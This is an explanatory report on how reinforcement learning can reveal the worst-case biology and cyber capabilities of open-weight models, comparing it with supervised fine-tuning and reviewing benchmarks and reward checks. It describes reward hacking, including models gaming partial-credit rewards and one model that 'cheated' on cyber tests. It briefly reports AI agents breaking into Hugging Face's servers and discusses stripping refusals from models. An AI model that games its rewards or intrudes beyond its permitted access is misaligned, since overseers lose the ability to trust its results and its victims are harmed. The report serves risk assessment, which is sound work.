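# Reinforcement learning as a test of how capable open-weight models can become in biology and cybersecurity

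## What worst-case testing of open-weight models asks, and where reinforcement learning comes in

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds to requests. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. "Open-weight" implies less openness than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

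Worst-case testing tries to estimate how good an open-weight model could become at dangerous work if skilled people retrained it for that purpose. Testers have focused on biology and cybersecurity, where they worry that a model could help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. One way they retrain models is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. Most of what follows concerns how much more capable reinforcement learning makes a model than simpler training does.

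### Why a test of the released model falls short

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who were preparing OpenAI's August 2025 release of the open-weight model gpt-oss, point out that these refusal rates measured only the released version, which an attacker can modify before using.

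Testing a model only as released is less misleading for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the developer of a closed model still controls access to it. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on a stranger's hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A test before release therefore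 has to cover what people might do with the weights for years afterwards, including with training methods that don't exist yet.

There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it cheaply, and users can keep their data private. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safety filters on closed models blocked the company's investigators, who used open-weight models instead.

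Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Its methods include clearer instructions, tools such as a web browser or a command line, repeated attempts and further training. Testers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain in practice is usually smaller.

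Elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because if a retrained model fails a hard task, the testers may have trained it badly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. "Worst-case" testing therefore can't establish the true worst case, and its results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

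### Two kinds of retraining, on an arithmetic puzzle

In a harmless example task, the model gets four numbers, say 4, 7, 8 and 8, and must combine them, using each exactly once, to make 24. One answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainers collect worked solutions from a person or a stronger model. The training program then adjusts the weights to make each word of a solution more probable, given the puzzle and the words before it. After enough examples, the model writes similar solutions and picks up the solver's approach. The trainers therefore need access to a person or model that can already solve the puzzles.

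In reinforcement learning (RL), trainers give the model puzzles without providing the solutions. One such puzzle is to write an expression that equals 24 using 4, 7, 8 and 8 once each. The model makes, say, sixteen attempts at the same puzzle. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and when the model works with tools, the rollout includes every command it issues and every result that comes back. A small program checks each expression and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two of the sixteen pass, training makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other fourteen less probable. If all sixteen fail, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from the puzzle, so in this simple form RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

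A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the result. Many tasks can't be checked this way. If the trainers wanted the model to explain its solution clearly to a ten-year-old, they would have to list what a clear explanation contains and have a second model grade each attempt against that list. The resulting score is a rubric-graded reward. Both kinds of reward can go wrong. If the checking program tests only whether the expression equals 24 and ignores which numbers it contains, "12 + 12" earns full marks on every puzzle, and training will reinforce that answer as soon as one rollout produces it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task.

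A rising score during training could also mean that the model is memorising the puzzles. Trainers guard against that by setting some puzzles aside before they start and measuring the result only on those. But when these held-out puzzles come from public competitions or published papers, the original developer may already have trained the model on pages that contain the answers.

Worst-case testing uses RL because an adversary who wants a model to do something few people can do will have few worked solutions for it to copy, but may have tasks and a way to score them. Like the puzzle, security exercises often come with an automatic check, but questions about laboratory work mostly do not. Developers also know RL well because they already use it heavily to build their own models. OpenAI made it the main method in its test of gpt-oss.

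### Willingness and skill

Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a model can score low on a dangerous task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. Suppose the puzzle model has learned to decline every puzzle with an 8 in it. On 100 held-out puzzles, it declines 50 and solves 30 of the rest, for a score of 30. Retraining that changes only its willingness might lead it to attempt all 100 and solve 60, which is still 60% of the puzzles it attempts. Retraining that improves its arithmetic but leaves the refusals alone might raise its score to 45, because it now solves 45 of the 50 puzzles it attempts.

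Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure what the model knew. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, refused none of 13 offensive cyber scenarios. It completed three of them at least once, and refusals can't explain its failure on the other ten.

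A test that doesn't separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of adding skill will mislead. Bengio and colleagues find that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones, so a tester should assume that any serious adversary will have a willing model. Adding skill takes more resources, and it is uncertain whether an adversary can do it. A researcher who applies RL to a model that refuses half the questions, and reports only the total score, may conclude that RL taught the model biology when it mostly taught the model to comply. Comparisons between models also mislead when one developer has trained its model to refuse and another has not.

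To separate skill from willingness, testers can report scores on the same held-out tasks for at least three versions of the model, namely the released model, the model after a change in willingness alone, and the model after training in the subject as well. The difference between the second and third scores is the gain in skill. If the testers also added a tool such as web browsing, its effect needs to be scored separately, since the tool may account for much of that difference.

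### Absolute and marginal risk

If testers have a trustworthy score for the retrained model, they can compare it with a fixed threshold, to judge absolute risk, or with what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI's threshold is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats.

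The second comparison is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other technology already allow. The argument for considering it is that withholding a new model protects nobody if anyone can already download one that is just as capable. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after releasing the weights.

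But small margins add up. Suppose experts score 60 on a test, the best open model scores 20, and each new release beats the last by 4 points. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, yet after ten releases open models match the experts. Bengio and colleagues warn of this, as do Wallace and colleagues, who therefore want developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

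Marginal risk depends on the difference between what the new model can do and what existing models can do, and testers can mismeasure the second as easily as the first. If they retrain the new model but test its older rivals as published, the rivals look weaker than an adversary could make them, and the new release looks like a bigger step than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison was done this way. Retraining every rival would fix the problem but cost several times as much. Testers must also decide whether to include closed models in the baseline. Closed models belong there if a determined person can get useful help from them despite the safeguards, and opinions differ on whether that is possible.

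### The assumed adversary

The result of any worst-case test depends on who is assumed to do the retraining. Zhang criticises developers for often leaving this assumption implicit, and proposes describing the person by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to set these before the evaluation starts, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

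The puzzle shows how the adversary's attributes affect the strength of a test. An adversary with fifty worked solutions and one rented computer can do a little supervised fine-tuning. An adversary who can write the checking program can generate unlimited puzzles and needs no solutions, but must pay for the rollouts. Ten passes over 10,000 puzzles at sixteen attempts each takes 1.6 million rollouts. That is affordable when each rollout is a few lines of arithmetic, but much less so when each is an hour of work in a simulated computer network. Whether the training run works depends on skill, since RL on large models takes engineering experience that SFT mostly does not. Data may be the tightest limit in biology, where writing good training questions takes people who have done the laboratory work.

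For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because a group that could train its own model of the same quality gains little from somebody else's release, so the marginal risk from that group is close to zero however capable it is. Someone with no money or training skill can do little beyond running models that others have retrained and posted online. Release therefore matters most for people who can retrain a released model but couldn't build one, and for those who download their retrained models.

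A company that tests with its best internal methods learns what a very well-equipped attacker could do, but may overstate the danger from everyone else. For a decision that can't be reversed, overstating the danger seems better than understating it. Testers probably make the opposite error more often, by spending a modest sum on elicitation and then describing the result as the most the model can do.

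### The tests that stand in for harm

Nobody can measure harm directly, so testers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Six of them carry most of the evidence:

- Professional CTFs are the hardest tier of a collection that OpenAI took from public capture-the-flag competitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) the solver must break into a deliberately weak program or system and recover a hidden string, the flag, which a program can check.
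- Cybench is an open-source benchmark of 40 CTF challenges from professional-level competitions.
- CyberGym uses real flaws in open-source software that the maintainers have since fixed. The model gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to find the mistake in a written laboratory procedure. In the short-answer version that OpenAI uses, an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%.
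- TroubleshootingBench, also from OpenAI, asks why an experiment went wrong. It has 52 procedures with three questions each, which scientists with doctorates wrote up from their own bench work and which do not appear online.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) poses practical problems from virology laboratories, many with images, and the model must pick out all the correct statements. Human experts average 22%.

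These tests are mostly harmless stand-ins. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker would both need to fix failed experiments, and a high score on that step falls well short of showing that a novice could complete the whole process of making a weapon. In cybersecurity, low scores are more informative, because a model that cannot solve exercises is unlikely to break into a defended network by itself.

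### How close open models stood in late 2026

An adversary starts from the best open model available, so the gap between that model and the closed frontier matters to both kinds of risk. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag on a general index of ability as of 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown by 29 days since then because a lag measured this way increases every day until a better open model appears. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI, a research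 organisation that tracks AI progress, had put the average general lag since January 2026 at four months.

In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found GLM-5.3 roughly level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the two leading open models it tested trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 roughly matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks and a model nearly seven months old on simulated network attacks with dozens of steps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities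 of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

When the frontier moves fast, a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another general index late in the year and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It cites an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, argues that results on private tests point to a gap almost twice as wide, but cautions that its data are imperfect and that some outside hosting services may run open models badly.

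On the other hand, AISI thinks its results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance, as a worst-case test would.

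## What supervised and reinforcement training can each teach, in theory

### The two objectives

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Supervised and reinforcement training both change these probabilities, but they differ in where the answers come from and how much weight training gives each one.

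SFT needs a demonstration d for each task x. Training changes the weights to increase

log P(d | x) = log P(d₁ | x) + log P(d₂ | x, d₁) + log P(d₃ | x, d₁, d₂) + …

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the tokens of the demonstration. Each token adds its own term, so the model gets a correction at every step. In every term the earlier steps are the demonstrator's and never the model's own, which becomes a problem on long tasks.

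In RL, the model writes the answers itself, and the aim is to raise its average reward. For each attempt y, training changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)

Here ∇ log P(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the model's average score on that task. The update makes attempts that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but makes them much less noisy.

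SFT is the special case in which an expert wrote y and the factor in front is always 1. Rejection fine-tuning is halfway between SFT and RL. Trainers sample the model's attempts, discard the failures and run SFT on the successes, which is roughly what the RL formula gives with pass-or-fail rewards and a baseline of zero.

### Scoring attempts against each other

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a cheap way to set the baseline. The usual method before it, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoided the expense in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by having the model attempt each task several times and using the group's average score as the baseline. The factor for attempt i is then

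Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

In the arithmetic puzzle, two of sixteen attempts passed. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each pass gets a factor of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If fourteen had passed, each pass would get only +0.38, and the two failures would get −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to whichever result is unusual for that task. It also limits how much one update can change the model, so that a few lucky attempts don't change it too abruptly.

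In GRPO, an attempt's value depends entirely on the other attempts in its group, so trainers usually use far more samples per task than other methods need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all sixteen attempts at the puzzle fail, or all sixteen pass, every factor is zero.

### When almost every attempt fails

A group of n attempts at a task with success rate s contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula as for pass@k.

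| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 40% | 98% | nearly all |

At a 0.1% success rate, the trainers need about 125 groups of eight attempts, or 1,000 attempts in total, to get one group that teaches the model anything. For hour-long cyber tasks, that takes about 1,000 hours of machine time. At 40%, almost every group is useful, because the eight attempts rarely all fail or all succeed.

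This is the main argument for doing SFT before RL. Suppose a few dozen demonstrations lift the success rate from 0.1% to 2%. The model is still bad at the task, but useful groups are now about nineteen times as common, and RL can improve the model from there. Trainers can also start with easier tasks or give partial credit. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used easier tasks when successes on its hard puzzles proved too rare. *DeepSeekMath* tried rewarding each step of a mathematical solution because a score only at the end may be too little to learn from on complex problems. Partial credit also encourages reward hacking, because it gives the model more ways to score without finishing the task.

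An average success rate can hide this problem. A model that averages 20% on a set of tasks might solve each one about a fifth of the time, which is close to ideal for RL. It might also always solve one task in five and never solve the others, in which case it learns nothing from any group. Judging whether an RL run had a fair chance therefore requires the success rate on each task.

### Errors that compound

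Demonstrations cover only the situations the expert got into. A model that copies them will eventually make a mistake and reach a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a kart-racing game as one of its tests. In such a game, an expert who never leaves the road provides no examples of how to get back onto it.

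Ross and Bagnell had already worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

One factor of T is there because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil up to T steps. Errors do grow this fast in some tasks. If ε is 0.1% and one mistake ruins every later step, the learner spends an average of 0.05 steps off course in a 10-step task and 4.9 steps in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long leads to about ninety times as many steps off course.

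The bound is much better if the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations that it creates itself. It becomes

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When it is easy to recover from mistakes, u is a small constant and the damage grows only in proportion to T. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

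This is the best theoretical argument for RL on long tasks. An RL model practises in the situations it creates. If it mistypes a command, it has to read the error message and try again, and the attempts in which it recovers score better. Recorded expert runs contain few such messages. But the better bound doesn't automatically apply to RL, because it was proved for a method in which an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches (Ross and colleagues). An RL model has to find the right actions by trial and error.

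The argument against imitation is also weaker than it once looked. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert during training does no better than one that only copies the expert's demonstrations. The T² bound applies to learners that minimise the number of wrong choices, whereas SFT maximises the log-probability of the right ones. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that with SFT's objective, and an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the total score has a fixed cap, as in a pass-or-fail task, the shortfall need not grow with T at all. The paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with these results.

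The proofs assume the network can match the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small open model copies a much stronger one. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert's choices vary. Foster and colleagues think imitation is probably unstable in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. Compounding error is therefore a reason to expect RL to help on long tasks, but experiments are needed to show how much.

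### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At a 2% success rate, a score carries about 0.14 bits on average, and at 0.1% about 0.01. A 1,000-token demonstration carries about 1,000 bits if the model typically gave each next token a probability of one half. Most of those bits concern phrasing and other things that don't matter, but even if only ten bear on how to do the task, the demonstration provides as much information as about 70 attempts at a 2% success rate.

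The score also doesn't show which steps led to it. GRPO applies the same factor to every token in an attempt, so when a model makes a mistake and then recovers, training reinforces the mistake too. Training can separate the mistake from the recovery only over many attempts. Imitation avoids this problem, and Foster and colleagues list not needing trial-and-error search among the reasons practitioners often prefer it.

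*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that a model can learn more from the scores by comparing attempts than by copying the successful ones. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and an unhelpful habit appears in two of the passes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the four passes, so it reinforces the habit that appears in two of them. GRPO compares all eight attempts and makes the habit less probable, because it appears in three-quarters of the failures but only half of the successes.

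These calculations favour SFT only where somebody can supply good demonstrations, and an adversary may not be able to.

### Whether RL can go beyond what the model already produces

RL can only reinforce answers that the model comes up with. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that RL of this kind makes no progress if the starting model cannot produce any correct answers. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every finite answer some positive probability. Strictly speaking, then, no language model meets the proof's condition, and in practice progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up within an affordable number of attempts.

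Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute in April 2025. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. The pattern shows in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with difficult competition mathematics. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

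| Length of RL training | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a held-out problem on one attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Most of the held-out gain came in the first 150 steps. After that, its score on the training problems kept rising while its held-out score barely changed, so much of the later improvement was probably specific to the training problems.

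Yue and colleagues had other evidence that RL was only making existing answers more frequent. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the 19 problems that one RL model solved were all among the 23 that its starting model solved. The starting models also assigned high probabilities to the RL models' answers. The researchers read the starting model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved and found a sound solution to 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

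The RL runs may have been too short. Nvidia researchers trained ProRL, a series of small models, with unusually long RL and reported that it solved problems the starting model couldn't. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then gave the models thousands of attempts at each question. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. If a checker occasionally accepts a wrong answer, thousands of attempts will make a model appear to solve problems it can't. This probably favours the starting model, because its answers vary more.

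Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the most direct reply in July 2026. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rewriting rules, and the reward depended on the final letter and on writing the steps in the right format. The hard problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the answer length limit. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step without being shown how. They then tried a similar task, simplifying logic circuits, with the open-weight model Qwen3-4B. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty with 16 attempts each,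 while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024.

These results show that RL can produce solutions that the starting model would practically never write. However, the tasks were built so that the model already knew every rule and lacked only the shortcuts. Most of the training problems for the artificial language were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, so rewards were not sparse at the start. The results also depended on the model's earlier training, as RL produced far fewer shortcuts when that training contained about as many reductions but fewer in unbroken chains.

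Other experiments also suggest that RL needs something to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), after SFT on two-part mathematical problems, RL extended a model to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, RL didn't help, even though the model had the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL strengthened individual mathematical skills, but that models mostly failed on problems that combined them and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. In contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes RL in stages that took a model to 100% on one family of puzzles.

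Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time and cannot check its work along the way. It completes the task about 3 times in 10,000. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model completes the task about a third of the time. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that RL only made existing behaviour more reliable, because the starting model could already do each step. But the starting model would need over 1,000 attempts to have a one-in-three chance of completing the task at least once.

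In worst-case testing, how much this difference matters depends on whether the adversary can try repeatedly and recognise a success. Someone with a program that checks answers can run a model without RL training a thousand times and keep the answer that works, so RL saves them money. In a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and in a laboratory, testing a thousand suggested protocols is expensive. A higher chance of success on the first attempt matters far more in both settings. Yue and colleagues also studied tasks in which the model gives a single answer, and they suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again might escape the limits they found. Cyber agents work this way, so the evidence for those limits is weakest in cybersecurity, where testers can use RL most easily.

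### What to expect from a model that has already had heavy RL

Most of these experiments started from models with little or no RL training. Testers now usually start from open-weight models that developers have already trained heavily with RL on mathematics and code, and the arguments above lead to different predictions for such models.

If the sparse-reward argument is right, RL should become easier to run as models improve. A model that already reasons well and handles tools will occasionally succeed on many new tasks, so it may not need SFT first. On tasks where it still never succeeds, RL would work no better for it than for a weaker model.

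If the argument from compounding errors is right, further RL should help less, because the model has already practised recovering from its own mistakes. It should help more where the new tasks involve tools or environments that the developer didn't train on. By the same argument, SFT on another model's recorded runs carries some risk, because it could replace habits that suit this model with ones that don't.

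According to the information argument, SFT works better than RL when the model lacks knowledge. Practice on mathematics does not teach a model facts about laboratory technique, and a page of text can teach those facts more efficiently than thousands of failed attempts. This advantage shrinks as the model approaches the skill of the best available demonstrator, because it has less left to copy.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the developer's own RL has already produced most of the gain, and more RL should add a few points at the first attempt and little or nothing over many attempts. Demonstrations from a stronger model could still expand what the model can do. Abdulsalam and colleagues' results suggest instead that RL can keep adding ability wherever new tasks require new combinations of skills the model already has. In their experiments, rejection fine-tuning led at first and RL overtook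 it only later, with the merged steps appearing thousands of updates into training. A short RL run should therefore produce a small gain under either account, and testers would need a much longer run to tell which is right.

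## Cyber training with rewards a program can check

A program can check the results of many security tasks. For example, it can check whether a model found a secret string or whether a malformed file crashed a piece of software. Trainers can therefore score thousands of rollouts without paying experts to read them, and the model can succeed in ways no expert thought of. The checks differ in how much a pass proves, which skills they overlook and how many tasks trainers can build around them.

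### Flags, protected files and crashes

A CTF check compares the solver's submitted string with the flag. If the flag is long and random, nobody will guess it, so a match shows that the solver obtained it, but not how. A model that finds the flag in a published solution passes as easily as one that breaks the cipher. Flags suit any problem whose solution reveals a secret, which covers most branches of security. But people write the good challenges by hand, so there are few of them. Cybench has 40, and researchers commonly use a version of the public picoCTF collection with 120.

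A protected-file check tests whether a model can get past a computer's access controls. Trainers give the model an ordinary account and put a random string in a file that only the administrator can open, and the model passes if it returns the string. This is closer to what an intruder does than solving a cipher puzzle. The check doesn't measure how detectable the model's actions were or what they damaged. It is also expensive, because every rollout needs its own machine, which the trainers must restore afterwards. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran each challenge on a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and used only ten challenges, partly to keep the cost down.

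A crash check runs a program on the model's input to see whether the program crashes. Engineers first build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints a report when the program misuses memory. CyberGym runs the input on two versions of the program, from before and after the maintainers fixed the flaw. To pass, the input must crash the old version but not the fixed one. The second run is meant to exclude inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason.

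Passing the check shows that the model reached a real flaw in real software, but crashing a program is far short of taking control of it. Many flaws also cause no such crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) lists logic errors, injection flaws and web security problems among those that need a different check.

Crash checks have the largest supply of realistic tasks, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records what breaks. By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 flaws. Shi and colleagues converted such flaws into tasks. They discarded about half of their candidates because the record of the fix was vague or mixed with other changes, which left about 1,400. They could not reproduce the original crash for another 15%, leaving about 1,200. In their benchmark, the model must also repair the flaw, so each task needs working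 tests of the program's normal functions. That requirement cut the number to 615, and they later extended the set to 920. A trainer who wanted only the crash check could use all of the roughly 1,200 tasks.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it misses | Supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | The solver obtained the secret string | How the solver obtained it | Tens to hundreds of handmade challenges, or unlimited generated ones of a few types |
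| Protected file | The solver could read what only an administrator should | Noise and damage on the way | One machine per rollout |
| Crash in the old version only | The input triggers a flaw that later changes removed | Flaws that cause no crash, and whether the flaw was the intended one | More than 1,000 tasks from public records, mostly in C and C++ |

### Random-Crypto

Handmade CTF challenges are scarce, so Muzsai and colleagues generated their own. Their program, Random-Crypto, picks one of 50 types of cryptography puzzle, chooses random keys and encrypts a random flag. A language model then adds a short story for context. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing. They used GRPO on a single graphics processor to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which could run Python code while it worked on the puzzles.

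A correct flag earned 1.0 point. The model could also earn 0.5 if its code ran without an error, 0.2 for a properly formed request to run code and 0.1 for putting the answer in the right format. It could therefore earn 0.8 of a possible 1.8 points without finding the correct flag.

On hard puzzles, correct flags were so rare that GRPO had to learn almost entirely from differences in the smaller rewards. In early experiments, the models learned to write tidy answers and stopped pursuing solutions. Muzsai and colleagues therefore trained on easy puzzles only. They also deducted points when the model invented the output of code it hadn't run, or gave a flag before doing any work. With these changes, the share of training attempts that found the flag rose gradually from about 10% to 30%, while the formatting score made most of its gains in the first fifth of the run.

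The size of the improvement on the test puzzles is unclear. The paper's introduction reports that pass@8 rose from 0.35 to 0.88. But its benchmark table lists 0.10 for the untrained model with code tools and no hints, and the table of trained models lists the 0.88 as a gain of 0.78, which also implies a start of 0.10. A score of 0.35 is also impossible on 50 puzzles, because it would mean solving 17.5 of them.

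The 0.35 may be the untrained model's score on only the easy puzzles. The text describes the trained models' results as covering the easy subset, and with 17 easy puzzles, 0.35 would mean six solved and 0.88 would mean fifteen. However, two other trained versions scored 0.90, which doesn't match any whole number of puzzles out of 17. Based on the tables, 0.10 is more likely to be the starting score, as long as the scores before and after training come from the same puzzles. If they don't, the true gain may be closer to 0.53.

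Either gain is large, but pass@8 overstates how dependable the trained model was. A model with a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on any one attempt would score 0.94 on pass@8. The trained model solved only 24% of the test puzzles in at least five of eight attempts, up from 2%.

The test puzzles also come from the same generator as the training puzzles, so transfer to other tasks is more informative. On picoCTF, the version that scored 0.88 gained 0.01, or about one of the 120 challenges. Two versions that received hints during training, one throughout and one only at the start, gained 0.11 and reached 0.18. The agent couldn't properly handle the files that came with 95 of the challenges, so 0.18 was probably close to the most it could score. On 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, only the version with early hints improved, from 0.04 to 0.19. Random guessing with one correct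 answer among eight options would score about 0.66 over eight attempts, so these results probably depend more on answering in the expected form than on cryptography.

Random-Crypto is good evidence that RL can teach a small model to use a tool on familiar puzzles. Today's open models already use tools well, so a tester shouldn't expect RL to improve them as much.

### Credit for partial progress

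Training on easy tasks avoids sparse rewards, but testers want to know about hard ones. In preliminary runs on the ten challenges that Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose, no model captured a final flag, so models could not have learned anything from a pass-or-fail reward on those runs. The researchers used public write-ups to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or gaining a first login. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints and the worst 5%, a difference that scoring only the final flag would not have shown.

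However, a person or a model has to judge whether each checkpoint was reached. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had people label 60 runs and then tested whether language models could replace them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best pipeline, in which one model summarised the log and another judged the summary, reached 0.72. With a different summarising model, agreement fell below zero whichever judge they used. A reward built this way has the same weakness as any grade from a model, so it loses much of the reliability that makes security tasks attractive for RL.

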